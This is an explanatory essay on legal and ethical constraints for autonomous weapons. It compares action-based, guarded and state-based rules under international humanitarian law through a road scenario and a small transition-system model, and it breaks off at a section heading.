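# Protecting civilians from autonomous weapons: rules about actions and rules about the state of the world

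## What are action-based and state-based constraints on an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It need not use artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense defines the term in almost the same words, and includes weapons that an operator can monitor and override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, since many states, campaigners and scholars share it, but they object that it is so broad that it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades.

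States have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework for weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. In September 2026 its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. It is still undecided whether that instrument will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

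Rules for autonomous weapons can differ in form as well as in strictness. An action-based constraint forbids a type of action in all circumstances. A state-based constraint specifies what the world must or must not be like, and leaves open how to bring that about. A guarded action rule falls between the two, permitting an action only when a stated condition holds. Someone has to choose among these forms before the weapon is switched on because of how it comes to fire.

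### From activation to strike

In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, Richard Moyes describes every weapon of this kind as following the same sequence. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and a machine analyses the data. If the result meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at that place and moment, without a person looking at the data first.

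Those conditions make up the target profile, a pattern of sensor readings that stands in for a type of target. Many landmines use weight, some anti-armour weapons use the shape of a heat source, certain torpedoes use sound, and some counter-missile systems use a radar signature. The profile is always a proxy, so it can also match things that aren't the intended target. A common anti-personnel mine contains a spring that gives way under anything heavier than about ten kilograms. It was designed for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a goat can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine has a bigger charge and a higher threshold, about 150 kilograms, so most people on foot won't set it off, but any bus will.

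Moyes therefore separates the things a designer means to hit from the things that fit the profile. Engineers can bring the two sets closer together. A profile tuned to the sound of individual enemy ships will match little else, while a profile for hot vehicle engines will also match any nearby lorry with a hot engine. But a very narrow profile will miss real targets whose sensor readings differ slightly from it. And where machine learning has produced the profile, its users may be unable to find out which features trigger it, and therefore unable to predict false alarms.

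In Moyes's terms, a gunner firing ordinary artillery applies force to a "where and when". The gunner may be wrong about what is at the coordinates, but a person has chosen the place and time of the strike. An autonomous weapon instead applies force to a "what", and its sensor readings determine the place and time.

So the officer who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular thing it will hit, and probably will not know when or where it will fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains the officer's legal duties. Views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, but the ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because the law requires humans to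 judge attacks and the weapon needs no human judgement after that point. On this view, the officer must make sure before activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change.

A rifleman who sees his target drop a weapon and kneel can hold his fire, even if nobody told him about that man in advance. With an autonomous weapon, whatever will spare the kneeling man must already be in place, such as a restriction in the target profile or a fence around the area. Supervision eases this limitation somewhat, since according to the ICRC an operator watches almost all present systems in real time and can step in. But the operator can only call off a strike, and only if the weapon is slow enough to allow it.

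An autonomous weapon might guard a stretch of road for two hours. Its target profile covers large vehicles, identified by heat and outline, and people on foot. An officer switches it on and leaves. A tank comes down the road, then a bus carrying troops to the front. An hour later the same bus returns with civilians aboard. An ambulance follows, and then an enemy soldier on foot with his hands raised in surrender. Broadly, the law allows an attack on the tank, and on the bus while it serves the troops. It protects the bus carrying civilians, the ambulance and the surrendering soldier.

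The bus is hard to classify because it gives off the same heat and has the same outline whether it carries soldiers or civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example, a civilian bus that carried military personnel and went back to purely civilian use before the strike. The soldier is also hard to classify, because a man laying down his rifle to surrender can produce much the same sensor readings as a man about to raise it to his shoulder.

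### Three forms of rule

"Never fire at a person" is an action-based constraint, or blanket ban. Applying it requires knowing only the type of act, not whether the person is a sniper or a civilian, or what will happen if the weapon doesn't fire.

"Fire only if no civilian is within the blast radius" is a guarded action rule. It attaches a test to the act, and the test must give the correct result at the time of acting. Moyes gives the general pattern for a machine as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". His least troubling example is a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when the radar signature of an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Such a rule is easier to apply at sea than on a road, because fewer protected things are likely to turn up at sea and they tend to be easier to recognise.

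"No civilian is harmed" is a state-based constraint. It doesn't specify an action, so the officer could satisfy it by fitting a smaller warhead, closing the road to civilian traffic, or not deploying the weapon. Anyone following it has to predict the weapon's effects, since the harm may occur after the shot and some distance away.

The guarded rule is easy to confuse with the state-based rule because it also mentions the world. A weapon that never fires cannot break the guarded rule, but the state-based rule is still broken if the tank drives past the weapon and harms civilians by shelling the next village. A drafter can remove this difference by writing "no civilian is harmed by this weapon". Whether such rewording can turn any rule of one form into the other is a separate formal question.

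*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, draws a related distinction between rules and constraints. Rules typically specify which actions a system may take in which context, while constraints specify what must not happen. If the system can satisfy a constraint, it is mathematically certain that a particular state will never come about, which is valuable when a breach would have very serious consequences. One way to enforce such limits is a "governor", a module that checks each plan before the machine acts on it and either allows or blocks it.

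Nallur's constraints may concern the machine's own behaviour as well as the state of the world, so they could include a ban on firing at people. His distinction therefore doesn't exactly match the one between actions and states. The guarantee covers only the world as the program represents it. If the sensors register the returning bus as a troop transport, the weapon can kill the passengers even though the proof is still valid. Nallur is doubtful about battlefield use because it is so hard to tell military from non-military objectives, and to weigh harm against the objective achieved, that it is hard to derive constraints for these judgments. He writes that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

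### The same road under three rules

We assume for now that the sensors make no mistakes and that nobody is standing near the road. Under the ban, to "fire at a person" means to select a person as the target, not merely to hurt someone. Article 36 also makes this distinction. It opposes profiles that identify people, but that doesn't commit it to opposing every strike that harms them. If the ban covered every strike that hurts a person, it would include strikes on tanks with crews inside, and the weapon could never fire.

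| On the road | Never fire at a person | Fire only if no civilian is within the blast radius | No civilian is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if no civilian comes to harm; perhaps required if the tank threatens a village |
| Bus with troops | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if no civilian comes to harm |
| Same bus with civilians | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ambulance | Allowed | Forbidden only if a civilian is aboard or close by | Forbidden if a civilian would come to harm |
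| Surrendering soldier | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids cases that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. It is under-inclusive when it permits cases that its purpose gives reason to forbid.

If the purpose is to protect civilians, the ban is badly under-inclusive on this road, because it leaves the weapon free to destroy the returning bus. It is also over-inclusive, because it protects an armed enemy infantryman walking past, and sparing him does nothing for civilians in itself. The guarded rule handles the bus correctly on both trips, but it lets the weapon kill the man with his hands up, since he is a soldier and no civilian is near him. Whether a rule is too broad or too narrow depends on its purpose, so this is a fault if the rule is meant to protect everyone who is out of the fight, but not if it is meant to protect only civilians. The same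 is true for an ambulance carrying only army medics and wounded soldiers.

The last two columns look alike mainly because the table shows only a single moment. If the bus of civilians comes round the bend just after the weapon fires at the tank, the weapon has kept the guarded rule, because the radius was empty when it fired, but civilians are still harmed. The same can happen if the tank's ammunition explodes and the blast reaches a farmhouse outside the radius. A guarded rule is only as good as its drafters' prediction of where harm will fall. A state-based rule leaves that prediction to whoever has to follow it, in this case an officer who left before the bus arrived.

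### Instructions in the machine and duties on its users

Each of these rules can be built into the machine, in software or in something as plain as the strength of a spring. It can also be a duty on the people and states that build and use the weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". The draft also calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. On the road, the two-hour limit is the officer's duty, and a timer in the weapon is one way to carry it out.

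The ban "never fire at a person" can be an instruction to the weapon or a duty on people. As an instruction, it means removing human outlines from the weapon's target profile. As a duty, it could follow the wording the ICRC proposed in August 2026, which would forbid anyone to develop or use a weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person.

A state-based constraint can also apply to the people who deploy a weapon, even when the weapon can't check whether it is met. One CCW rule confines certain landmines to marked areas that soldiers monitor and that fencing or other means protect, "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". The mine itself still responds only to weight above a threshold, so fences and guards have to keep civilians away. This protection lasts only as long as the fences and guards remain, and Article 36 notes that fences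 decay and monitors have to flee while the mine keeps working.

It is a problem if people treat an instruction in the machine as fulfilling their own duty, and Moyes worries about this with the "unless" pattern. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A machine that holds fire only when it recognises something protected reverses that presumption, because civilians are spared only if they look like civilians to a sensor. A commander who trusts the mechanism may also use the weapon in places or for periods that would otherwise seem too risky, which could leave civilians worse off than if there were no mechanism. Moyes proposes that, for the legal judgement, users should have to assess the likely harm as if the weapon could not recognise and avoid civilians, and treat any lives the mechanism saves as a bonus. The ICRC similarly holds that technical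 safeguards do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

The two levels also came up in the 2026 negotiations. The December draft required those who design and develop such weapons, as well as those who use them, to take its prohibitions into account. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text states adopted in September no longer refers to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. If a treaty follows that text, more of the burden will rest on the person who activates the weapon. Yet engineers wrote the profile that treats both trips of the bus alike, perhaps years before the officer on the road used the weapon.

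## What does the principle of distinction require, and in what form?

The principle of distinction, which protects the passengers on the returning bus, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Its main treaty text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that applies chiefly to wars between states and binds only the states that have ratified it. Customary law binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed, and the ICRC's study of customary law found that the Protocol's definition of a military objective applies as customary law in both international and civil wars. Jes Rynkeby Knudsen, head of the law department at the Danish Defence Command, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* (2024) that the Danes have found no convincing argument against that conclusion.

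The principle of distinction is at its core a rule about actions, since it forbids making a civilian "the object of attack". But whether the rule protects a particular person or bus depends on facts that can change within the hour. So to obey it, an officer has to know who is there and what they are doing, which a blanket ban would not require.

### The articles and their form

The table shows what each main rule forbids or requires, which facts it depends on, which moment matters, and whose knowledge counts.

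| Article | What it forbids or requires | Facts it depends on | When | Whose knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Forbids attacking anyone hors de combat | Capture, surrender or incapacity, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | At the attack | What the attacker recognises or should recognise |
| 48 | Requires parties to direct operations only against military objectives | Who is a combatant and what is a military objective | "At all times" | Not stated |
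| 50(1) | Defines civilians, and requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian | Membership of armed forces or related groups | When doubt arises | Whoever is in doubt |
| 51(2) | Forbids making civilians the object of attack, and violence or threats meant mainly to spread terror | Who is a civilian; the aim and purpose of the violence | At the attack or threat | Not stated |
| 51(3) | Lifts a civilian's protection | Whether the civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities | Only while that lasts | Not stated |
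| 51(4) | Forbids indiscriminate attacks | The aim, what the weapon can be directed at, and whether its effects can be limited | At the attack | Not stated |
| 51(5) | Forbids bombarding separate targets in a town as if they were one, and attacks with excessive expected civilian harm | The layout of the area; expected harm and anticipated advantage | For excessive harm, before the attack | For excessive harm, the attacker's expectations |
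| 52(2) | Forbids attacking objects that are not military objectives | The object's contribution to military action and the advantage of destroying it | "In the circumstances ruling at the time" | Not stated |
| 52(3) | Requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | Its normal purpose and its present use | When doubt arises | Whoever is in doubt |
| 57 | Requires feasible checks, precautions and warnings, and an end to attacks that turn out to be unlawful | The target's status, the expected harm and the available alternatives | From planning until the strike | Those who plan or decide; for cancelling, not stated |

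Where the articles don't address knowledge, military lawyers have a general standard called the "Rendulic rule", after a defendant in a trial that followed the Second World War. As Nathan Wood, a specialist in the ethics and law of war, describes it in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they made their decision. The standard is therefore stricter for people who can see more. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at an enemy before firing, but the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can't tell which men his first pass has wounded.

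The rules take several forms. Article 51(2) is close to a pure action-based constraint, and the Protocol requires states to observe it "in all circumstances". Article 52(2) is a guarded action rule, because it permits an attack on an object only if the object meets a test at that time. Although the proportionality rule in Article 51(5) mentions harm, it is action-based rather than state-based, because it forbids launching an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive. A commander who expects excessive deaths breaks the rule even if everyone survives, but one who reasonably expects no deaths doesn't break it if a family dies.

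The closest thing to a state-based constraint is the duty in Article 57 to choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm. This duty specifies a result and leaves the means open, but it requires only what is feasible. No article requires that no civilian be harmed. As Wood points out, commanders may attack knowing that civilians will die, as long as the target is military, they have minimised the harm, and the harm is proportionate to the military gain.

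### How an object becomes a military objective

Article 52 defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective, and then defines military objectives. The international lawyers Sassòli and Cameron observe that humanitarian law rarely defines what is permissible. They consider it unavoidable here because nobody can give a positive definition of a civilian object, and they see an advantage in emphasizing that the overwhelming majority of things may not be attacked. Defining civilian objects by exclusion also means that weapons designers have no complete list of protected objects to work from.

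An object must meet two conditions to count as a military objective. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The tank on the road qualifies as a military objective by nature, as do warships, fighter jets and military radars. According to the ICRC, the military contribution of these objects depends less on context, and they are easier to distinguish from civilian objects. By contrast, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks used by fleeing civilians.

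The bus qualifies by use, and only while it is carrying troops. It could also qualify by purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. If the enemy has assigned it to move a company to the front tomorrow, it might be a lawful target today, even parked and empty. But an attacker would have to know the enemy's plans, and the ICRC considers the clues to such plans too varied and dependent on context to standardise in a target profile.

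Location is the least intuitive way for something to become a military objective. Knudsen reports that the committee that added the word gave no reasons, but the records of the negotiations show that an area of land can count as an "object". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives the example of an army that wants to stop the enemy from settling in or passing through an area. The area is then a military objective, and the army may shell it to close it off. The commentary limits this to the combat area, but Knudsen sees little sense in limiting location this way when nature, purpose and use have no such limit.

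The road itself could be a military objective if enemy forces need it to advance. That would permit an attack to close the road, subject to the other rules, but would not make a civilian bus on it a target. The attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to the bus's civilian passengers against the military advantage of closing the road.

In cases of doubt, Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Its examples are places of worship, homes and schools, but it introduces them with "such as", so it plausibly covers an ordinary bus. It does not cover a tank, which isn't normally dedicated to civilian purposes. A soldier who sees a bus and can't make out who is inside can easily apply the presumption. The officer on the road never sees the bus, so he can't be in doubt about that particular one. For the presumption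 to protect the passengers, he has to apply it beforehand to any bus that might come along.

### How people gain and lose protection

The Protocol defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or a few related categories. Army medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. Article 57 requires attackers to check that a target is not under special protection, and this check covers an ambulance even if everyone aboard is in uniform.

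A civilian can become a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities, and stays one only for as long as that lasts. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance with three tests, all of which an act must meet. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations*, summarise them:

- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
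- It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation.
- It must be specifically designed to support one side to the detriment of the other.

Whether a civilian's participation is direct doesn't depend on whether the harm would have happened without it. A civilian lookout for an ambush is participating directly even if the ambush would have succeeded without him, while someone who finances weapons isn't, even if the attack couldn't have happened without the money. Planting and detonating a roadside bomb is direct participation, but assembling or smuggling its components isn't.

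A man crouching at the roadside may be burying a bomb or changing a tyre. If he is burying a bomb, he is a lawful target until his participation in hostilities ends. Even observing the whole physical act may not establish whether someone is a lawful target. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is participating directly in hostilities if he means to help the enemy, but remains protected if he is stealing for personal gain, although his movements could be identical in both cases.

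Combatants can gain protection just as quickly. Under Article 41 a person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender (for example, by laying down his rifle and raising his hands), or cannot defend himself because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. He must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape, so a badly wounded man who keeps shooting is still a lawful target.

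There is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. It concludes that only humans can reliably judge such gestures in context. Wood replies that the law only requires the surrendering soldier to express himself clearly, so his opponent doesn't have to work out his private intentions. A weapon would have to recognise acts such as dropping a rifle and raising both hands. Whether sensors can do that reliably is an empirical question, but Wood is right that the legal test for surrender concerns expression. This does not apply to the weapons thief, whose legal status depends on his intention.

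Article 40 sets a firmer limit by forbidding anyone to conduct hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that weapons which cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may breach this rule, especially in swarms, because they could keep striking people already out of the fight. Wood largely agrees. He accepts that an anti-personnel weapon arguably needs at least a minimal means of recognising such people, unless its users deploy it in a way that avoids the problem, for example for a single strike, so that it can't return to kill the wounded.

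### Two strikes with the same outcome

Suppose a civilian mechanic is standing beside the road as an enemy tank passes. A gunner fires at the tank, expecting the blast to kill the mechanic too. He has no feasible way to spare the mechanic, and one death is not excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the tank. The law permits this shot. It would not permit him to aim at the mechanic, even if the blast happened to destroy the tank and the outcome was the same.

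A rule based only on outcomes has to permit both shots or forbid both. So does a rule based on expected outcomes, since the gunner could have predicted the same result in each case. To separate the two shots, a rule has to refer to what the attack was directed at, which is a fact about the act. A description of the resulting world could include that fact, as in "no civilian has died from a shot aimed at him", but only by referring to the act.

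An attack can also violate the principle without hurting anyone. If the gunner aims at the mechanic and misses, he has still made a civilian the object of attack.

Some lawyers think aim matters less when civilian deaths are certain. According to Wood, the International Criminal Court and some scholars would find a breach of distinction, not merely a question of proportionality, if an attacker could destroy a command centre only by also killing the civilians inside. Wood rejects this because it would reward armies for placing hostages in their headquarters. Article 51(7) of the Protocol gives him some support because it forbids using civilians to make places immune from attack, although Article 51(8) adds that an enemy who does this does not release the attacker from his own duties towards them. Wood's view also fits the proportionality rule better, since that rule would matter in far fewer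 cases if every certain civilian death already made an attack unlawful.

It doesn't follow that a human must aim each shot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find that states and experts disagree about the basic character of the law. On one view, the law concerns only effects, so armies may divide the work between people and machines however they like, provided the anticipated or actual effects are lawful. On another, the law also requires people to make evaluations and judgements. The example of the mechanic shows that the law concerns more than who is killed. But a machine that reliably picked out tanks might also be said to direct its fire at tanks, so the example doesn't show whether a person has to make the choice.

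### What the weapon is directed at

A gunner directs his attack at whatever he has chosen to hit. With an autonomous weapon, "directed at" could refer to the officer's aim in switching the weapon on, the class of things its profile matches, or the thing that triggers the strike. The three differ when the returning bus passes. The officer wanted to stop enemy forces, the profile matches large hot vehicles, and the weapon hits a bus full of civilians.

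The officer's aim can't be enough by itself. A commander who shells a whole town in the hope of hitting soldiers also has a military aim, but Article 51(4) forbids attacks that are not directed at a *specific* military objective. The profile isn't enough either. If civilian vehicles match it as closely as troop carriers do, it doesn't show that the weapon was directed at the troop carriers.

The ICRC focuses on what triggers the strike. It holds that a separate attack occurs each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object. In its view, each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and the machine is never the attacker, even if people describe it as making decisions. The ICRC therefore demands that the officer ensure every possible strike is lawful before he leaves.

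The ICRC would call activating a weapon meant for troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if the officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles on the road to set it off, or if he didn't know what else might set it off. Predicting this is manageable only if he restricts the weapon's targets and the area and time in which it operates, and the ICRC wants a treaty to impose such limits.

But in considering "every possible strike", the officer has to allow only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. If the bus had alternated between carrying soldiers and civilians all week, its return with civilians was foreseeable, and he should not have activated a weapon that would hit it. He might have met the standard, even though the passengers died, if the enemy had commandeered the bus for the first time that morning and he had good reason to think they would keep it.

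### When an attack begins and how much it includes

An alternative to the ICRC's view is to judge each engagement separately, on the facts at the moment something triggers the weapon. The wording of Article 52(2) gives this reading some support, since "the circumstances ruling at the time" most naturally means the time when the bus is hit. On this reading, the strike was unlawful whatever the officer had foreseen, because the bus was a civilian object when the weapon fired.

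It is hard to say who made that attack. Article 57 imposes its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and nobody is doing either at the moment of the strike. If the attack starts only then, the officer's decision an hour earlier was mere preparation, and the rules on precautions no longer clearly apply to it. The ICRC avoids this problem by placing the attack at the last point where a human makes a judgement. The bus's status at the time of the strike still matters under this approach, because that is what the officer has to predict.

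Lawyers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a mine counts as an attack. The ICRC notes that, under a 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as a soldier lays a mine. In its older commentary on *Additional Protocol I*, however, the ICRC says an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person, which could be later. Knudsen, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers that test unsuitable when an army scatters mines to close a route to the enemy. He argues that laying them is an attack because of its intent and purpose, whether or not anyone is nearby. His reasoning suits an autonomous weapon guarding a road, which also closes a route as soon as someone switches it on.

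A further question is whether several strikes can count as one attack. Suppose the weapon destroys the tank in open country, and later destroys a supply lorry beside a farmhouse, killing the family inside. The lorry alone might not justify those deaths, but if the two strikes are one attack, the officer could also weigh the value of the tank against them.

Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only for strikes that belong together and form a finite operation. For example, an officer might send several loitering weapons, which circle while they search for targets, against enemy radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system. The officer may then weigh each strike against the advantage expected from the whole assault. Without such a connection, the advantage of each strike has to justify the harm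 it causes. The tank and the lorry on the road are connected only because they happened to pass the same weapon, so the ICRC would probably not let the officer assess the two strikes together.

The duty to cancel an attack also continues after activation. Article 57 requires someone to stop an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but doesn't specify to whom. An officer who has left after activating the weapon would not see that the target is not military, but the ICRC argues that leaving doesn't end his duty. In its view, instructions given in advance are not enough on their own, and the officer may have to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene and spare civilians.

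### Wood's case for distinguishing attacks from weapons

Wood thinks the principle of distinction requires the people who use a weapon to direct their attacks at military objectives. It doesn't require the weapon itself to tell civilians from combatants, which rifles and bombs can't do. Whether a weapon with poor recognition is lawful therefore depends on where it is used, just as a large bomb is unlawful in a crowded market but may be lawful in a desert. Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, which Wood thinks misreads the principle.

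Wood thinks distinction is often a simple matter of recognising objects for weapons that attack equipment, since few civilian things resemble a warship or an incoming missile. He accepts that civil wars are harder, because fighters may wear no uniform and civilians may carry guns for their own protection. For these he suggests a program that treats everyone as a civilian until it detects conclusive evidence of direct participation in hostilities, such as a person pointing a weapon at friendly troops. The program would miss many lawful targets, such as a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone, which would be a military disadvantage but not a breach of the law. It would be a guarded action rule that permits fewer attacks than the law does.

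Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians working inside and an office building next door. He stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons moderately well. The commander knows in advance that the drone would kill all the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

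The obvious objection is that the drone singles out the cleaner and shoots him, whereas the bomb kills him only because he is near the target. Wood replies that the drone can't attack anyone because it is not an agent. It carries out a process that the commander started and directed at the command centre, just as he would have directed the bomb. If failing to separate civilians from soldiers made the drone unlawful, the bomb would be worse, since it can't separate them at all. Wood concludes that the commander would normally be obliged to choose the drone, because Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

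Wood and the ICRC agree that the legal duties belong to people and that the setting matters, but they disagree about what the object of the attack is. Wood takes it to be the command centre, so the cleaner's death is incidental harm. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement as a separate attack, so the cleaner would seem to be the object of one. A soldier who shot the cleaner because he honestly believed the mop was a rifle might have an excuse. The commander has no such belief, because he knows that the drone will select some civilians, though not which ones.

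The ICRC's reading appears to forbid the drone and allow the bomb, although the bomb would kill more civilians. But Wood's reading becomes less convincing when there is no building. He also discusses an anti-tank weapon that may mistakenly hit some of the civilian construction vehicles working in the area. He thinks using it could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC would call this use indiscriminate if the officer could reasonably expect those vehicles to trigger strikes.

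In the city, the commander has identified one specific military objective before he releases the drone. In the anti-tank case, he has identified only a type of target and a region, and is relying on the weapon to find the objectives. If "enemy armour in the region" is specific enough for Article 51(4), then almost any civilian vehicle the weapon hits by mistake can be described as incidental harm and judged by proportionality, rather than by the ban on attacking civilian objects. Like the anti-tank commander, the officer on the road has chosen only a stretch of road and a profile, so whether the bus was the object of his attack depends on how broadly he may legally describe his target.

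## Can a rule of one form be rewritten in the other?

A rule of one form can usually be rewritten in the other, but someone has to supply information the original rule doesn't contain. To turn "no civilian vehicle is struck" into instructions about when to fire, a designer has to know what might happen after each shot. Turning a ban on an action into a condition on the world is easier, because it only requires a record of what the weapon has done. But the resulting condition is about the weapon, not civilians. A small model of the road is enough to work through both translations.

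### The road as a transition system

A transition system describes how a situation can develop. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of possible next states for each action in each state. If an action has several possible next states, the outcome depends on something the agent doesn't control. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gives the example of a car turning left at a junction, which may end up on the new road or in a collision, depending on what the other drivers do.

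In this model the weapon watches one vehicle and can fire or wait. Launching takes no time, and the shot then takes one step to land. In any step a bus may swap its troops for civilians, or the reverse, but a tank never changes. A real bus could not change its passengers while a shell is in the air, but a loitering weapon might need several minutes to arrive, which is long enough for passengers to change at a bus stop.

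| State | Next state if the weapon waits | Next state if it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in view | Tank in view | Shot heading for tank |
| Troop bus in view | Troop bus or civilian bus in view | Shot heading for troop bus |
| Civilian bus in view | Civilian bus or troop bus in view | Shot heading for civilian bus |
| Shot heading for tank | Military vehicle struck | Not available |
| Shot heading for troop bus | Military or civilian vehicle struck | Not available |
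| Shot heading for civilian bus | Military or civilian vehicle struck | Not available |
| Military vehicle struck | No change | Not available |
| Civilian vehicle struck | No change | Not available |

Each form of rule now has an exact definition:

- An action-based constraint is a set of forbidden actions, such as {fire}, and it applies in every state.
- A guarded action rule gives, for each action, the set of states in which the weapon may take it. "Fire only at tanks and troop buses" pairs the action "fire" with the set {tank in view, troop bus in view}.
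- A state-based constraint is a set of bad states that the system must never enter, here {civilian vehicle struck}.

Under these definitions, a ban is a guarded rule that permits the action in no state. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead pair each action with the condition that prohibits it, so for them a ban is a constraint whose condition is always true.

Whether a rule looks like a ban also depends on how finely its drafters name the actions. If "fire at a bus" counts as an action, then "fire only at tanks" is a blanket ban on it. Drafters could also name "fire at a civilian bus" as an action and ban that, but the weapon would still have to detect who was aboard. The ban on attacking civilians in Article 51(2) of *Additional Protocol I* likewise defines the banned action by who the target is.

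### From a condition on the world to a rule about firing

The obvious way to turn a rule about states into a rule about actions is to forbid any action that could lead directly to a bad state. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) applies this test to imaginary robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected zone around it, and a robot may not make a move that would leave two zones overlapping in a forbidden way. The test suits these robots because the overlap appears as soon as a robot moves.

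The one-step test fails on the road because it checks only the state immediately after an action. Firing at a troop bus leads to the state "shot heading for troop bus", in which nobody has been hurt yet, so the test allows the weapon to fire. After firing, the weapon can only wait, and the shot may kill civilians.

The designer therefore has to work backwards from the bad state:

1. Start with every state except the bad ones.
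2. Remove any state in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose possible next states all belong to the remaining set.

Let S be the set of all states and B the set of bad ones. The calculation starts with W₀ = S \ B. Each pass forms Wₖ₊₁ by keeping the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ. The calculation ends when a pass removes no states. The result is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions guarantees that the weapon avoids B indefinitely.

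In the road example, the first pass removes both states in which a shot is heading for a bus, because the weapon can only wait there and the shot might strike a civilian vehicle. The state with a shot heading for a tank stays. The second pass removes nothing, since a weapon watching a bus can always keep waiting. Five of the eight states remain.

Step 4 then allows the weapon to fire at a tank. If a bus is in view, the weapon may only wait, no matter who is aboard. The rule "no civilian vehicle is struck" has become "fire at tanks, never at buses", which doesn't mention civilians. A weapon can follow the new rule if it can tell a tank from a bus. The treaty proposal to allow only military objectives by nature as targets has a similar form.

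No rule looser than a ban on every shot at a troop bus would be certain to prevent a civilian strike, though the ban may seem harsh. From any state that the method removes, a run of bad luck can lead to a civilian strike whatever the weapon does. Any plan that is certain to avoid such a strike must therefore use only the actions that the rule allows. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for rules of this kind that restrict groups of robots as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals.

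The result changes if the condition covers harm from any source. Suppose a tank left alone for one more step may shell a village, and a shot fired now would stop it in time. If the bad states include "village shelled", waiting is no longer safe. The weapon is then obliged to fire, because firing is the only action it is permitted to take.

If the tank could shell the village before the shot arrived, neither firing nor waiting would be certain to prevent the shelling. The method would remove the state "tank in view" itself, and no rule about the weapon's actions could guarantee the condition. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) formalizes one version of the principle that "ought implies can", in which an agent ought to bring something about only if it has a choice that would ensure it. Under that version, nobody operating the weapon at that moment has a duty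 to guarantee the village's safety, although someone may have had a duty to evacuate it the day before.

### From a ban to a condition on the world

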